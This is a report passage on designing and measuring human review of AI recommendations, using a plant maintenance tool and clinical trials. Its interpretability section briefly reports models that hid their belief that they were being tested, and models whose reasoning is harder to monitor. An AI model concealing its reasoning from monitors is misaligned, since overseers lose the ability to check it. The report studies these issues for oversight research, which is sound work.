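The time per case should come from a trial where the plant's own engineers check realistic recommendations, including some wrong ones. Adelard notes that organisations may adopt AI to increase throughput or to employ less skilled, cheaper staff. If the plant's business case counts the engineer's hours as a saving, the plant can't also rely on those hours for checking.

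A reviewer needs authority to refuse, and refusing should take no more effort than accepting. The Polish rules gave counsellors the authority but made them write a justification only when they disagreed. The plant could ask for one line of explanation whether the reviewer accepts or refuses.

The tool should make no recommendation in some conditions. EASA has developers define an operational domain, the range of conditions in which a system is designed to work, and notes that the acceptable range for one measurement may depend on another. For example, vibration that is normal at full power might be worrying at half power. A model can give a confident answer outside its domain, so separate software should check the conditions. In an exercise described in Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026), regulators, operators and developers considered AI for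 monitoring nuclear plants and suggested tight boundaries to keep an AI application within the conditions it was trained on. But the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* lists the practical boundaries of AI applications as still needing clarification, so the plant will have to work out most of the details itself.

Software can also enforce limits on what the tool recommends. Adelard points out that such limits may show that the outputs are safe, but a random number generator could stay within them too. Even if every postponement within the manufacturer's service interval is safe, the plant still has to show that the tool chooses better than a simple rule would. Nuclear News reports that participants in the nuclear exercise also suggested checking AI output against rule-based software or physics models.

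The specification also needs measures that show when practice departs from the plan. Each measure should have a threshold and a named person who must respond when results cross it.

Finally, the specification should state who may raise the autonomy level and what evidence they need. A maintenance manager whose budget would benefit from the change is a poor choice. The evidence should come from the version of the model in use, because Adelard warns that retraining can introduce new errors that seem unrelated to the change. Lowering the level should be much easier, since an engineer who suspects a fault can't wait for a committee to approve it.

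### Do the hours add up?

In the earlier example, the tool made 60 recommendations a week and the engineer had time to check half. Suppose the plant now wants to use the tool on a second turbine, which would bring the total to 120. The engineer still has ten hours a week to check them, or 5 minutes for each recommendation.

If a real check takes 20 minutes, the engineer can check only 30 of the 120 recommendations. Checking all of them would take 40 hours a week, 30 more than the engineer has. The plant can add those hours, reduce the number of recommendations, or admit that it is delegating 90 decisions a week to the tool.

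Suppose, as before, that the tool is wrong in 2% of cases and a proper check catches three-quarters of the errors. For the table, suppose also that errors are equally likely in checked and unchecked cases.

| Plan | Recommendations checked | Approved without a check | Errors taking effect per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 30 hours | 120 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Limit the tool to 30 recommendations | 30 | 0 | 0.15 |
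| Delegate 90 | 30 | 90 | 1.95 |

Under the third plan, about 101 errors take effect in a year, compared with 31 under the first and 8 under the second. The engineer catches fewer than 19% of all errors, although the plant's safety argument may still be based on 75%. Spending 5 minutes on every case is acceptable only if a trial shows that checks this short catch enough errors.

With a limit of 30, crews will do some work that could have waited. But there is little reason to postpone a job if postponing it isn't worth 20 minutes of an engineer's time, and the plant can afford a second engineer if most postponements are worth much more than that.

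A manager could also openly authorise the third plan, though this would not make the delegation less risky. The plant would then need the evidence appropriate to a tool that acts alone on those 90 jobs, and the specification would have to say that the tool does so.

The calculation should use figures from a busy week. If recommendations double just before an outage, a plan based on the yearly average will fail when the engineer has the least time to spare.

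### A specimen for the maintenance tool

The example below uses illustrative figures and assumes that the plant chose the limit of 30. A planner picks the jobs that the tool may assess, so the tool doesn't control which ones the engineer considers. This is close to what Adelard calls "human in command", where an AI system performs only specified tasks and only on request. Adelard suggests this arrangement for more critical uses, or as a first phase before a system gets more autonomy.

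| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether a scheduled service on a turbine bearing that crews can reach at any time may wait past its due date. |
| Excluded uses | Pumps and other equipment that support a safety system. Air filters, which have a pressure threshold. For bearings that crews can reach only in an outage, the tool may show readings and repair history but make no recommendation. |
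| Intended autonomy level | Decision support. The tool recommends, the engineer decides, and a planner changes the schedule. |
| What the tool may do alone | Collect and analyse readings, and make recommendations on jobs that the planner has chosen. Standing approvals are not allowed. |
| Reviewer | A maintenance engineer who is qualified to plan bearing work without the tool, or a deputy with the same qualification. If neither is available, no job moves. |
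| Evidence besides the output | The vibration trend from the plant's own monitoring system, the latest oil analysis, the last inspection report, and any earlier postponements on the same machine. |
| Time and workload | 20 minutes per case, based on a trial. The engineer has ten protected hours a week, enough for 30 cases, including any test cases. |
| Authority to refuse | The engineer may refuse any recommendation. Accepting and refusing each require one line of explanation. Managers may not count refusals against the engineer. |
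| When the tool must abstain | After a sensor replacement, until the engineer has compared the new sensor with another instrument. Also when readings or turbine load fall outside the range in the training data, or when the oil analysis is missing. |
| Limits enforced by software | Read-only access to the schedule. At most 30 recommendations a week. No postponement beyond the manufacturer's maximum service interval, and no second postponement of the same job. |
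| Handover | If the tool abstains or fails, jobs keep their original dates. The engineer plans one of the 30 cases each week without the tool, to stay in practice. After a failure, the tool restarts only when the engineer has checked its data and agreed. |
| Signs of departure from the plan | Over three months, the engineer catches fewer than 75% of the known errors that the plant has inserted as tests. Or the median check in any month takes less than 15 minutes. The reliability manager must investigate within a week. |
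| Raising the level | The plant's safety committee decides. It needs tests of the current model, six months of review results, a new safety analysis and a new workload sum. |
| Lowering the level | The engineer or the shift manager may do this immediately. |
| Revision | After three months of use and then every year. Also after retraining, a change in staffing, a proposal to add equipment, or a wrong postponement that the engineer missed. |

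Software enforces some entries in the document, so they hold whatever the engineer does. For example, the tool can't issue a 31st recommendation or write to the schedule. The instruction to read the inspection report, however, depends on the engineer following it. A designer should therefore check whether software could enforce each entry, and plan to measure whether people follow the rest.

The plant could show its regulator a specification like this before buying anything. EASA recommends early, non-binding discussions between authorities and applicants to avoid late surprises. It suggests covering the intended function, operational limits and human role before the details of approval.

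### Paperwork and guesswork

A company can easily treat a specification as one more form to fill in. Most of the measures that Poretschkin and colleagues list for dividing tasks between people and AI are things to document, and a company could complete them all without changing how anyone works. Formal rules also didn't determine how Polish job centres used their tool.

A numerical specification can at least be compared with practice. If the document allots 20 minutes per case and the log shows 5, someone can see the difference and ask about it. Those 5 minutes might pass as appropriate if the document only required "appropriate human oversight".

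The objection that nobody knows enough at the start is harder to answer. The SafeTeam Consortium describes a cycle in which new technology changes how people work, which then requires further changes to the technology. It designed its own method mainly for improving existing systems, and says that an entirely new system may need a modified approach. The plant's first estimate of 20 minutes could easily be wrong, since the engineers in the trial had never used the tool in an ordinary week.

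The plant therefore needs a document that it can revise, and must revise when specified events occur. Adelard similarly recommends that the developer decide in advance how often to repeat a risk analysis, based on factors such as how uncertain or complex the application is.

Revising the document can mean approving the drift it was supposed to prevent. Suppose the plant discovers that checks take 5 minutes and simply changes "20" to "5" in the document. The change would be reasonable if a trial showed that 5-minute checks caught as many errors. Any revision that reduces checking should therefore need the same evidence and approval as raising the autonomy level, and the plant should keep the old versions.

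Whether early specification prevents informal delegation is still an open question. A good study would give similar teams the same tool, have only some of them start with a detailed specification, and compare how many planted errors each team caught a year later. The guidance from EASA, the nuclear regulators and Fraunhofer rests on engineering judgement rather than such a comparison.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) presents a method for specifying AI systems along EASA's lines and applies it to an aircraft collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks. The method produced a more detailed description of the AI component's operating conditions than earlier work on the same use case. That should help the people who build and test the system, but it doesn't show whether a pilot would notice bad advice from it.

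## Giving reviewers a way to check an opaque model

The plant's specification gives the engineer 20 minutes for each bearing and the authority to refuse, but the engineer may still have no way to tell a good recommendation from a bad one. Designers have tried software that explains its output, withholds it until the reviewer has recorded a view, or shows how uncertain it is. They have also tried software that shows other evidence next to the output, questions the reviewer's reasoning, or prepares the decision without recommending anything.

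The aim in each case is appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones. A design that only makes people more trusting or more suspicious does not achieve this, because it reduces one kind of mistake while increasing the other.

### Explanations and their trials

An explanation of an opaque model usually comes from a separate calculation that estimates how much each input pushed the output, and in which direction. For an image, the software may colour the regions that mattered most. The maintenance tool might list "steady vibration" and "normal oil temperature", each with a bar showing its weight.

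*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested such explanations on clinicians who diagnosed patients from written case descriptions. Their accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw a standard AI model's predictions with explanations, but fell by 11.3 points when the predictions came from a systematically biased model. Explanations did not offset that drop. The clinicians had a fair chance of spotting the bias, because the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80 (University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*).

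Explanations may add little even when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with an AI's prediction, and then with the prediction plus a map of the image regions behind it. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the map added. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant.

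The review rated only eight studies, or 15.7% of those it covered, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, researchers randomly assigned 118 people without medical expertise to see one of three kinds of explanation. Ratings for understanding, trust and satisfaction were highest among those who saw counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change for the AI to change its answer. But people can be satisfied with the explanation of a wrong answer, so these ratings don't show that anyone caught more mistakes.

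*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026, *Decision Support Systems*) investigated why explanations sometimes make decisions worse. The researchers asked 200 people online to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. Everyone could consult an AI's answer, and about half also saw how the car's features had affected it. The model was originally 98% accurate, so they altered its inputs until it was right only half the time.

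They then counted how often people changed their first answers. People made an average of 1.0 harmful switches, from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one, and 0.6 helpful switches, from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one. Consulting this AI therefore lowered their average score by about 0.4 correct answers out of 12.

People who found the AI more transparent made more harmful switches overall. Perceived transparency directly reduced harmful switches (−0.26 in the study's statistical model), but these people also considered the AI more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome. Through those two beliefs, perceived transparency increased harmful switches by 0.43, for a net increase of 0.17. The net increase in helpful switches was also 0.17, so people who found the AI more transparent followed it more whether it was right or wrong.

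The evidence against explanations themselves is weaker. These figures concern how transparent the AI seemed to people. They answered that question after the tasks, so those who had followed the AI may have judged it more favorably. Seeing explanations correlated only weakly with harmful switches (0.105), which could be due to chance in a sample of 200. The stakes were also low, and nobody learned during the tasks whether their answers were right.

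Explanations can expose an error. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, a study of people reading radiology reports, when readers and the AI were both wrong, seeing the explanation for the AI's prediction shifted the readers' judgement to the correct answer. This may be because they could compare the explanation with the report. The maintenance engineer has no comparable text against which to check a prediction of a bearing's condition in October.

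### Why a wrong answer can come with a convincing reason

Suppose that 2% of the bearings the tool recommends postponing can't safely wait. The odds that a given recommendation is wrong are then 2 to 98. New evidence changes the odds according to how much more often it appears with wrong recommendations than with right ones:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if wrong) ÷ P(evidence if right)

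If 90% of right recommendations and 90% of wrong ones come with a plausible explanation, a plausible explanation leaves the odds of an error at 2 to 98. The engineer may feel much surer about this bearing but has learned nothing about it. If explanations instead look odd for half of the wrong recommendations and a tenth of the right ones, an odd explanation multiplies those odds by five and raises the chance of an error from 2% to about 9%.

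Wrong recommendations often have plausible explanations because both come from the same model and the same data. If a loose sensor reads too low, the tool recommends waiting and gives low vibration as the reason. This explanation accurately describes how the model reached its recommendation, but the model is wrong about the bearing. Other explanations only approximate how a complex model behaves, so they may be incomplete or misleading, as Matschak and colleagues point out.

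An explanation also makes the model's output easier to accept. The specification requires the engineer to give one line of reasoning with every decision, and an engineer in a hurry could copy that line from the explanation on the screen.

An explanation that reveals a fault helps only a reviewer who recognises the fault and acts on it. The clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues were shown such explanations, but to benefit they had to recognise that bone density was irrelevant to the diagnosis and trust that conclusion enough to reject the model's answer.

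### Making the reviewer answer first

A forced first judgement makes the reviewer record a view before seeing the model's output. At the plant, the engineer would study the evidence, enter "wait" or "service now", and only then see the recommendation. This is meant to stop the engineer from starting with the model's answer and looking for reasons to confirm it. Researchers call this a form of cognitive forcing. An early study, *To trust or to think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), concluded that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI.

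Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with an AI that got worse as people used it. They recruited 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students. Each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's recommendation before each recording. The other half first classified the sound and rated their confidence, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

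The researchers told the physicians in the instructions that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations so that 90% were right in the first block of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth. In the last block they also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, which gave the physicians another clue that something was wrong.

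The physicians' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed. More experienced physicians did no better.

They weren't following the AI blindly, since they would then have scored zero in the last block. In the first block, the AI alone would have scored 90% against their 81%. From the second block onwards, they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than the forced group's first answers, which did not get significantly worse during the trial. The physicians could evidently still recognise an abnormal heart sound.

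Requiring people to answer before seeing the AI's answer didn't improve accuracy overall. In the last block, the group that had to answer first scored 52%, barely better than chance, while the group that saw the AI's answer first scored 65%.

There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in the last block, so any physician who disagreed with it was right. Each time someone in the forced group switched to the AI's answer, they gave up a correct one.

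Schlicker and colleagues can only suggest why physicians did this. Those in the forced group became less confident in their first answers, though these stayed about as accurate as before. Across the trial, physicians' confidence in their diagnoses also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. They had read that the AI was 96% accurate, so they may have concluded that the mistakes were their own.

That conclusion would have been reasonable given what they had read, just as the engineer can reasonably side with a more accurate tool when nothing else is known about a case. But if a physician is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 96% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they should disagree on only about two recordings in ten. In the last block this physician would disagree with the AI on eight in ten, which is strong evidence that the AI is no longer right 96% of the time. A physician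 listening to one heart sound after another may not keep count of the disagreements, but software could, because a forced first judgement gives it both answers.

Making people answer first may also have increased their self-doubt. A physician who has recorded "normal" eight times and then seen "abnormal" from the AI each time has a record of disagreeing with it, while someone who saw the AI's answer first may never have formed a separate view. This might explain why the forced group did worse, but the trial didn't test it.

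The difference in the last block could also be partly or wholly due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from about 2 points in the forced group's favour to 27 points against it. However, the two groups' scores changed differently across the four blocks, and this difference was statistically significant (p = 0.037). The trial therefore gives good reason to doubt that answering first protects people from a failing AI, and weaker reason to think it harms them.

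Few real systems go from 90% to zero within 40 cases. Real faults may be subtler or come and go. The blocks came in the same order for everyone. The trial also can't separate the effects of the wrong recommendations and the mismatched displays in the last block. The physicians knew little about each patient beyond age group and sex. In a clinic they would have more information, but also less time and more distractions.

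A plant might still require engineers to make the first judgement, because Schlicker and colleagues think this may preserve people's skill, though it takes more time. It would then need a rule for when the engineer and the tool disagree. For example, if the engineer enters "service now" and the tool recommends waiting, the service could keep its date unless the engineer finds new evidence that the bearing can wait. The tool's recommendation wouldn't count as new evidence, so the engineer couldn't postpone the service out of self-doubt alone.

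### Help that stops before the answer

Software can also support the steps that lead to a decision without recommending an answer. For a bearing, it could show the vibration trend next to those of neighbouring bearings, along with how long earlier bearings with a similar pattern lasted. It could also flag that nobody has opened the latest inspection report. The engineer then has to draw a conclusion, because the software doesn't suggest one.

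The plant's specification already limits the tool to help of this kind for bearings that crews can reach only during an outage.

Without a recommendation, the engineer loses the model's answer even when it is right. The neurosurgeons read scans more accurately with a prediction than without one, and a plant with a good model might give up a similar benefit. Software that makes no recommendation can still steer a decision. If it shows five similar bearings that lasted until autumn and leaves out two that failed, the engineer will probably decide to wait. A designer therefore has to specify how the software selects past cases and let the engineer see the ones it left out.

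None of the trials described here compared this kind of support with a recommendation. The argument for it is that people can't defer to an answer they never see, which is plausible but doesn't establish how well they would decide.

### Showing where the model is uncertain

If a tool shows how uncertain it is about each recommendation, this can help a reviewer decide which ones to check. Suppose 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and the reviewer has time to check 200 and catches three-quarters of the errors among them. If the reviewer picks 200 at random, they will contain about 4 errors, and the reviewer will catch about 3. If the reviewer instead checks 200 that the tool marked as uncertain, and these contain 16 of the errors, the reviewer will catch about 12.

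This works only if the model marks most of the cases it gets wrong. A loose sensor can produce readings that look normal, so the model may give a wrong recommendation with high confidence. The display can then make matters worse, because the engineer may take the lack of a warning to mean the case is safe.

The plant could test the display by grouping past recommendations by their stated confidence and checking how many in each group were right. That would take a long time, because at 30 recommendations a week and an error rate of 2%, the model makes only about 31 errors a year, and the plant may never find out about some of them.

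Schlicker and colleagues recommend indicators of uncertainty, as do Matschak and colleagues, but neither team tested them. Matschak and colleagues also suggest warning people when an explanation may be imprecise. The software would need a reliable way to recognise such cases, or the warning would appear everywhere and people would ignore it.

### Evidence from outside the model

Independent evidence can reveal an error even if nobody understands the model. Suppose a laboratory finds metal particles in the oil of 80% of bearings that can't wait and 5% of those that can. If the tool recommends postponing work on a bearing and the laboratory finds particles in its oil, the odds that the recommendation is wrong rise 16-fold, from 2:98 to 32:98. The probability of an error rises from 2% to about 25%, which may well justify opening the bearing. A clean sample lowers it to about 0.4%.

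The calculation assumes that the laboratory and the tool don't tend to make mistakes on the same bearings. If the tool already uses the oil results, or if a second vibration display gets its data from the same loose sensor, the extra evidence is worth much less than it appears.

The evidence also has to be clear enough for someone to act on. The physicians in the heart-sound trial could replay the recordings as often as they liked, but many still accepted wrong recommendations. Interpreting a heart sound takes judgement, and they had read that the AI's judgement was excellent. A laboratory report with a stated limit for metal particles gives the engineer firmer grounds for refusing the postponement. The plant could also block the postponement automatically when a result is above that limit.

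### Questions for the reviewer

Software can also prompt reviewers to examine their reasoning before it accepts a decision. Matschak and colleagues suggest asking people to justify switching from their first judgement to the AI's answer, and reminding them that the final decision is theirs. Their experiment didn't include either measure.

The wording and timing of such questions probably matter. The heart-sound trial suggests that people may already doubt themselves more than they doubt the AI, so asking "Are you sure?" after they disagree with it could push them towards its answer, much as paperwork pushed the Polish counsellors towards their tool's. It would be better to ask about the evidence, whether or not the engineer agrees with the tool, for example "Which reading does this depend on, and when did somebody last check that sensor?"

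An engineer who sees the same question 30 times a week will soon have a standard reply. Asking it less often, or only when two sources of evidence conflict, might keep it useful for longer.

These designs can handle the same fault quite differently. Suppose the loose sensor reads too low while the bearing is wearing out, and the tool recommends waiting.

| Design | What the engineer might see | How much it helps |
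|---|---|---|
| Explanation | "Vibration low since March" | Not much, because it gives the false reading as a reason to wait |
| Forced first judgement | The vibration trend, before the recommendation | Not much, if the engineer's view depends on the same sensor |
| Uncertainty display | "97% confident" | Not at all, because the reading looks normal |
| Support without a recommendation | A sudden drop in vibration that neighbouring bearings don't share | It gives the engineer a reason to suspect the sensor |
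| Independent evidence | Metal particles in the latest oil sample | It contradicts the recommendation |
| Question | "When did somebody last check that sensor?" | It reveals the fault if the engineer goes to look |

The table would look different for another fault. For example, if the model gave too much weight to a bearing's age, an explanation might be the quickest way to find out.

### Can researchers find a model's real reasons?

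The explanations in these trials describe a model's behaviour from outside. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside the model, and their work might one day show reviewers the model's real reasons for a decision.

Anthropic's interpretability team long hoped to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into components and describing how these work together. A complete account has proved difficult, and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team has moved much of its effort to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already uses monitors based on this approach, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar move at Google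 DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents one way to make the translation. One copy of a language model learns to describe in words the numbers that represent the model's internal state at some point. A second copy learns to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. The training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction, so a description that leaves out important information earns a low reward.

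Anthropic's researchers used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They supported these findings with other methods, which is necessary because the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or even for making sense to people. A description can help the second copy reconstruct the numbers and still mislead a human reader.

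Reviewers might instead read the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer, though they could miss steps that the model never wrote down. The written reasoning may also be getting less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

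Some researchers are more optimistic. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that people can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early image model seemed interpretable, but after ordinary improvements to the design, 99–100% of them were. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the broader claim a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers may be able to trace a model's reasons much sooner than many expected. They would still have to work out how thousands of understandable neurons combined to produce a particular recommendation.

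For now, these methods are more useful to developers and investigators than to a reviewer with 20 minutes. The translation method wouldn't work directly on a maintenance model that only handles sensor readings, because it depends on copies of a model that can already write. Even a perfect account of the model's reasons wouldn't reveal the loose sensor, because the model would be recommending a delay based on the low reading.

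### Can trained judgement replace understanding?

Wood and Rebera think people can use some opaque systems responsibly without understanding how they work. They begin by claiming that no set of rules covers everything that matters in a situation. For example, a targeting system might correctly identify an enemy soldier but miss that he is bathing and poses no immediate danger. An experienced officer may notice this and hesitate without consulting a rule.

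They argue that people can apply the same sensitivity to the system itself. An animal handler can't see into an animal's mind, but learns from small cues what it is about to do. Operators could similarly get to know an AI system, including the signs that it is reaching the limits of its ability. Explanations might help, but would be only part of this.

Wood and Rebera also treat judgement as a limited resource that fatigue, stress and too many decisions use up. By default, people should therefore not use an opaque system. A commander should consider one only if she would otherwise run out of judgement for the decisions that matter most, and only if conventional software or colleagues can't take over enough of the work. She might then let a system intercept incoming missiles by itself and make the other decisions herself. If someone lacks the character or self-knowledge to make this choice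 well, a superior should make it for them.

Wood and Rebera don't present an experiment, and the heart-sound trial is a problem for parts of their argument. In their account, a commander has to know both her own limits and the system's. But most of the physicians in the trial failed to notice that the AI was getting worse, even when the sounds no longer matched the displays, and experience didn't help. The physicians in the forced group also misjudged themselves, losing confidence even though their first answers stayed about as accurate as before.

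The trial doesn't settle the question, because 40 recordings are too few for anyone to get to know a system. The physicians were trained in medicine, and Schlicker and colleagues call for studies of people trained specifically for oversight. The comparison with animals also has a weakness, because a handler sees within seconds how an animal responds, while the maintenance engineer may wait six months to learn whether a recommendation was right. The plant could shorten this wait by training engineers on old cases, showing them the evidence and the tool's recommendation as they would have looked at the time, and then revealing what happened to the bearing.

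Wood and Rebera treat judgement as a resource. They say that someone who has delegated tasks to an opaque system should finish the day with almost none left, since otherwise the delegation was unnecessary. But someone with so little judgement left is poorly placed to check what the system did. Wood and Rebera's argument is therefore better suited to deciding openly which tasks to hand over, and under what limits, than to reviewing a steady flow of recommendations. It would support the plant's decision to keep the tool away from pumps that serve a safety system. People can make that decision calmly, months in advance and without a recommendation on the screen.

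Wood and Rebera describe judgement as one layer of protection alongside technical and institutional ones, so they don't expect it to catch everything. They also expect people who use opaque systems only when necessary to keep their skills, but admit they have no sure remedy when a system always takes over the same kind of task. This problem could affect the maintenance tool, which gives advice on the same kind of bearing every week.

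## Measuring whether people still decide

Under the plant's specification, the tool recommends and the engineer decides. The signatures on file will be consistent with this whether or not the engineer checks anything, so the plant has to measure what the engineer does. Software can log most of the necessary data, but finding out which recommendations were wrong is harder.

### What to count

| Measure | How to calculate it |
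|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Recommendations accepted ÷ all recommendations |
| Override rate | Recommendations rejected ÷ all recommendations |
| Errors caught (*c*) | Wrong recommendations rejected ÷ all wrong recommendations |
| False rejections (*f*) | Right recommendations rejected ÷ all right recommendations |
| Change of mind | First judgements changed to match the tool ÷ first judgements that differed from the tool |
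| Time per case | Median time between opening a case and deciding it |

If *e* is again the model's error rate, then:

override rate = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*

accuracy after review = (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) + *ec*

The second formula assumes that rejecting a wrong recommendation produces the right decision, which is true if the only options are to postpone a job or do it on time.

The agreement rate is 100% minus the override rate, so the first formula shows that a high agreement rate can come from either an accurate tool or inattentive engineers. Suppose engineers accept 97% of recommendations and never reject a correct one. The tool may be wrong in 3% of cases, with engineers catching every error, or it may be wrong in half of all cases, with engineers catching only 6% of the errors.

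The share of errors the engineers catch would distinguish the two, but a missed error looks like any other acceptance in the log. To find some of these errors, crews could open a random sample of the bearings whose service the engineers agreed to postpone.

### When review lowers accuracy and still pays

Suppose the tool recommends postponing 1,000 jobs and 50 of the recommendations are wrong, a higher error rate than in the earlier examples. Engineers override 30 recommendations, and 6 of those overrides are correct.

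| | Tool right | Tool wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers accept | 926 | 44 | 970 |
| Engineers override | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The engineers agree with the tool in 97% of cases and catch 12% of its errors. They also reject 24 of its 950 right recommendations (2.5%). The tool alone would have been right in 95% of cases, but after review only 93.2% of decisions are right. A manager who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the engineers were making the decisions worse.

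But the two kinds of mistake have different costs. If a wrong postponement costs 100 and an unneeded job costs 1, the tool's errors cost 5,000 without review. With review, the plant pays 4,400 for the 44 errors the engineers missed and 24 for the unneeded jobs, or 4,424 in total. The review saves 576 even though it lowers accuracy.

The 1,000 checks take about 333 hours of engineers' time, so the review avoids about 1.7 unneeded jobs per hour. It is worth doing if those jobs would cost more than an hour of an engineer's time, which is likely if each job occupies a crew for a day.

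On the same figures, the plant would spend far less if it postponed nothing. It would do 950 unneeded jobs at a cost of 950, rather than 4,424. At these prices, a postponement makes sense only if the chance that it is wrong is below about 1 in 100. With 24 false rejections, the engineers would have to catch at least 41 of the 50 errors before the tool saved the plant any money. The plant can work out this minimum before it buys the tool.

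It should also report *c* and *f* separately. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), some researchers do this, while others combine the two kinds of reliance into a sum or a ratio. Suppose the plant adds the percentage of errors caught to the percentage of correct recommendations accepted. An engineer who accepts everything scores 100, and so does one who rejects everything, although their mistakes cost the plant very different amounts.

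### Separating influence from agreement

An engineer who accepts a wrong recommendation might have made the same mistake alone, so accepting it doesn't necessarily mean they deferred to the tool. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) explain that a common measure of over-reliance counts every acceptance of wrong advice, even if the person's own first answer was also wrong.

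Recording a first judgement helps to separate these cases. Four patterns are the most informative:

| First judgement | Tool | Final decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The reviewer took good advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The reviewer ignored good advice |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The reviewer resisted bad advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The reviewer took bad advice |

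Researchers calculate two rates from these rows. Relative AI reliance is the number of cases in the first row divided by the total for the first two rows. Relative self-reliance is the number of cases in the third row divided by the total for the last two. An ideal reviewer scores 1 on both. A count of changed minds would combine the first and last rows, which are the tool's best and worst possible effects.

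*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) develops a larger set of measures from these patterns. It defines influence as a system's capacity to change a user's mind, including their confidence, through its output. It applies the measures to four medical studies with about 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians, although the listed group sizes add up to 314. In each study, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's output, and then gave a final answer.

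| Study | Final answer agreed with the AI | Clinician changed the first answer | Automation bias | Self-anchoring bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy | 81% | 8% | 0.21 | 1.90 |
| X-ray | 72% | 24% | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| ECG | 79% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| MRI | 71% | 6% | 0.02 | 6.94 |
| All four | 79% | 8% | 0.19 | 2.00 |

The automation bias score compares how often clinicians took bad advice with how often they resisted it. The self-anchoring score compares how often they ignored good advice with how often they took it. Both are odds ratios, and a score well above 1 indicates a bias.

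Clinicians agreed with the AI in 79% of cases but changed their minds in only 8%, so most of the agreement existed before they saw its output. A manager who saw only the agreement rate might have worried that they were deferring to the AI. Overall, too little reliance on the AI was the bigger problem. When a clinician was wrong and the AI was right, the clinician usually kept the wrong answer. In the MRI study, clinicians did this about seven times as often as they switched. Campagner and colleagues report that explanations made this problem worse in the MRI and ECG studies.

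They also calculate an influence index, which is the clinicians' agreement with the AI after seeing its output minus their agreement beforehand, both corrected for chance. The index was 0.27 for X-rays, 0.14 overall and about zero for MRI scans. Correcting for chance matters at the plant because, if the tool recommends postponing 95% of jobs and an engineer who never sees its output also postpones 95%, they will agree on about 90% of jobs by chance.

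These results don't show that clinicians at work resist AI. Most of the AI systems were simulated, the cases were old, and about 12,000 of the decisions came from the endoscopy study. Everyone also answered before seeing the AI's recommendation, which may have made them more attached to their answers, although physicians who did the same in the heart-sound trial often gave up right answers. Of the 22 experiments Raees and Papangelis examined, 20 had participants answer first, and 20 used people without relevant expertise. The research therefore describes a situation unlike that of an experienced engineer who sees the recommendation first.

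Campagner and colleagues did not correct their results for the number of comparisons, and they advise against using all their measures at once. One of their combined scores is hard to interpret. When the clinician and the AI are both right from the start, this counts as appropriate reliance only if the clinician becomes more confident, so a clinician who was right and already certain lowers the score.

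### Cases decided without the tool

The plant can measure the tool's influence on the engineer without asking for a first judgement in every case. Its specification already requires the engineer to plan one of the 30 weekly cases without the tool. If software picks that case at random and stores the tool's recommendation where the engineer can't see it, the plant can later compare the recommendation with the engineer's plan.

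Suppose that after a year there are 50 such cases in which the tool would have recommended postponement. The engineers postponed 35 of them (70%) without seeing the recommendation, whereas they accept a recommendation to postpone 97% of the time when they can see it. The difference of 27 percentage points is an estimate of how much the recommendation sways them. With only 50 cases, the 95% interval for the 70% runs from 56% to 81%, so the plant can be fairly sure that the tool influences the engineers, but not by how much. To learn whether the influence is good, the plant would still need to find out which of those jobs could safely wait.

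Solans, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System*, made a similar comparison with more than 400 people who played an online game about drilling for oil. A control group played without advice, while the other groups got advice of low, medium or high accuracy. The researchers measured reliance by the distance between where a player drilled and where the system suggested drilling.

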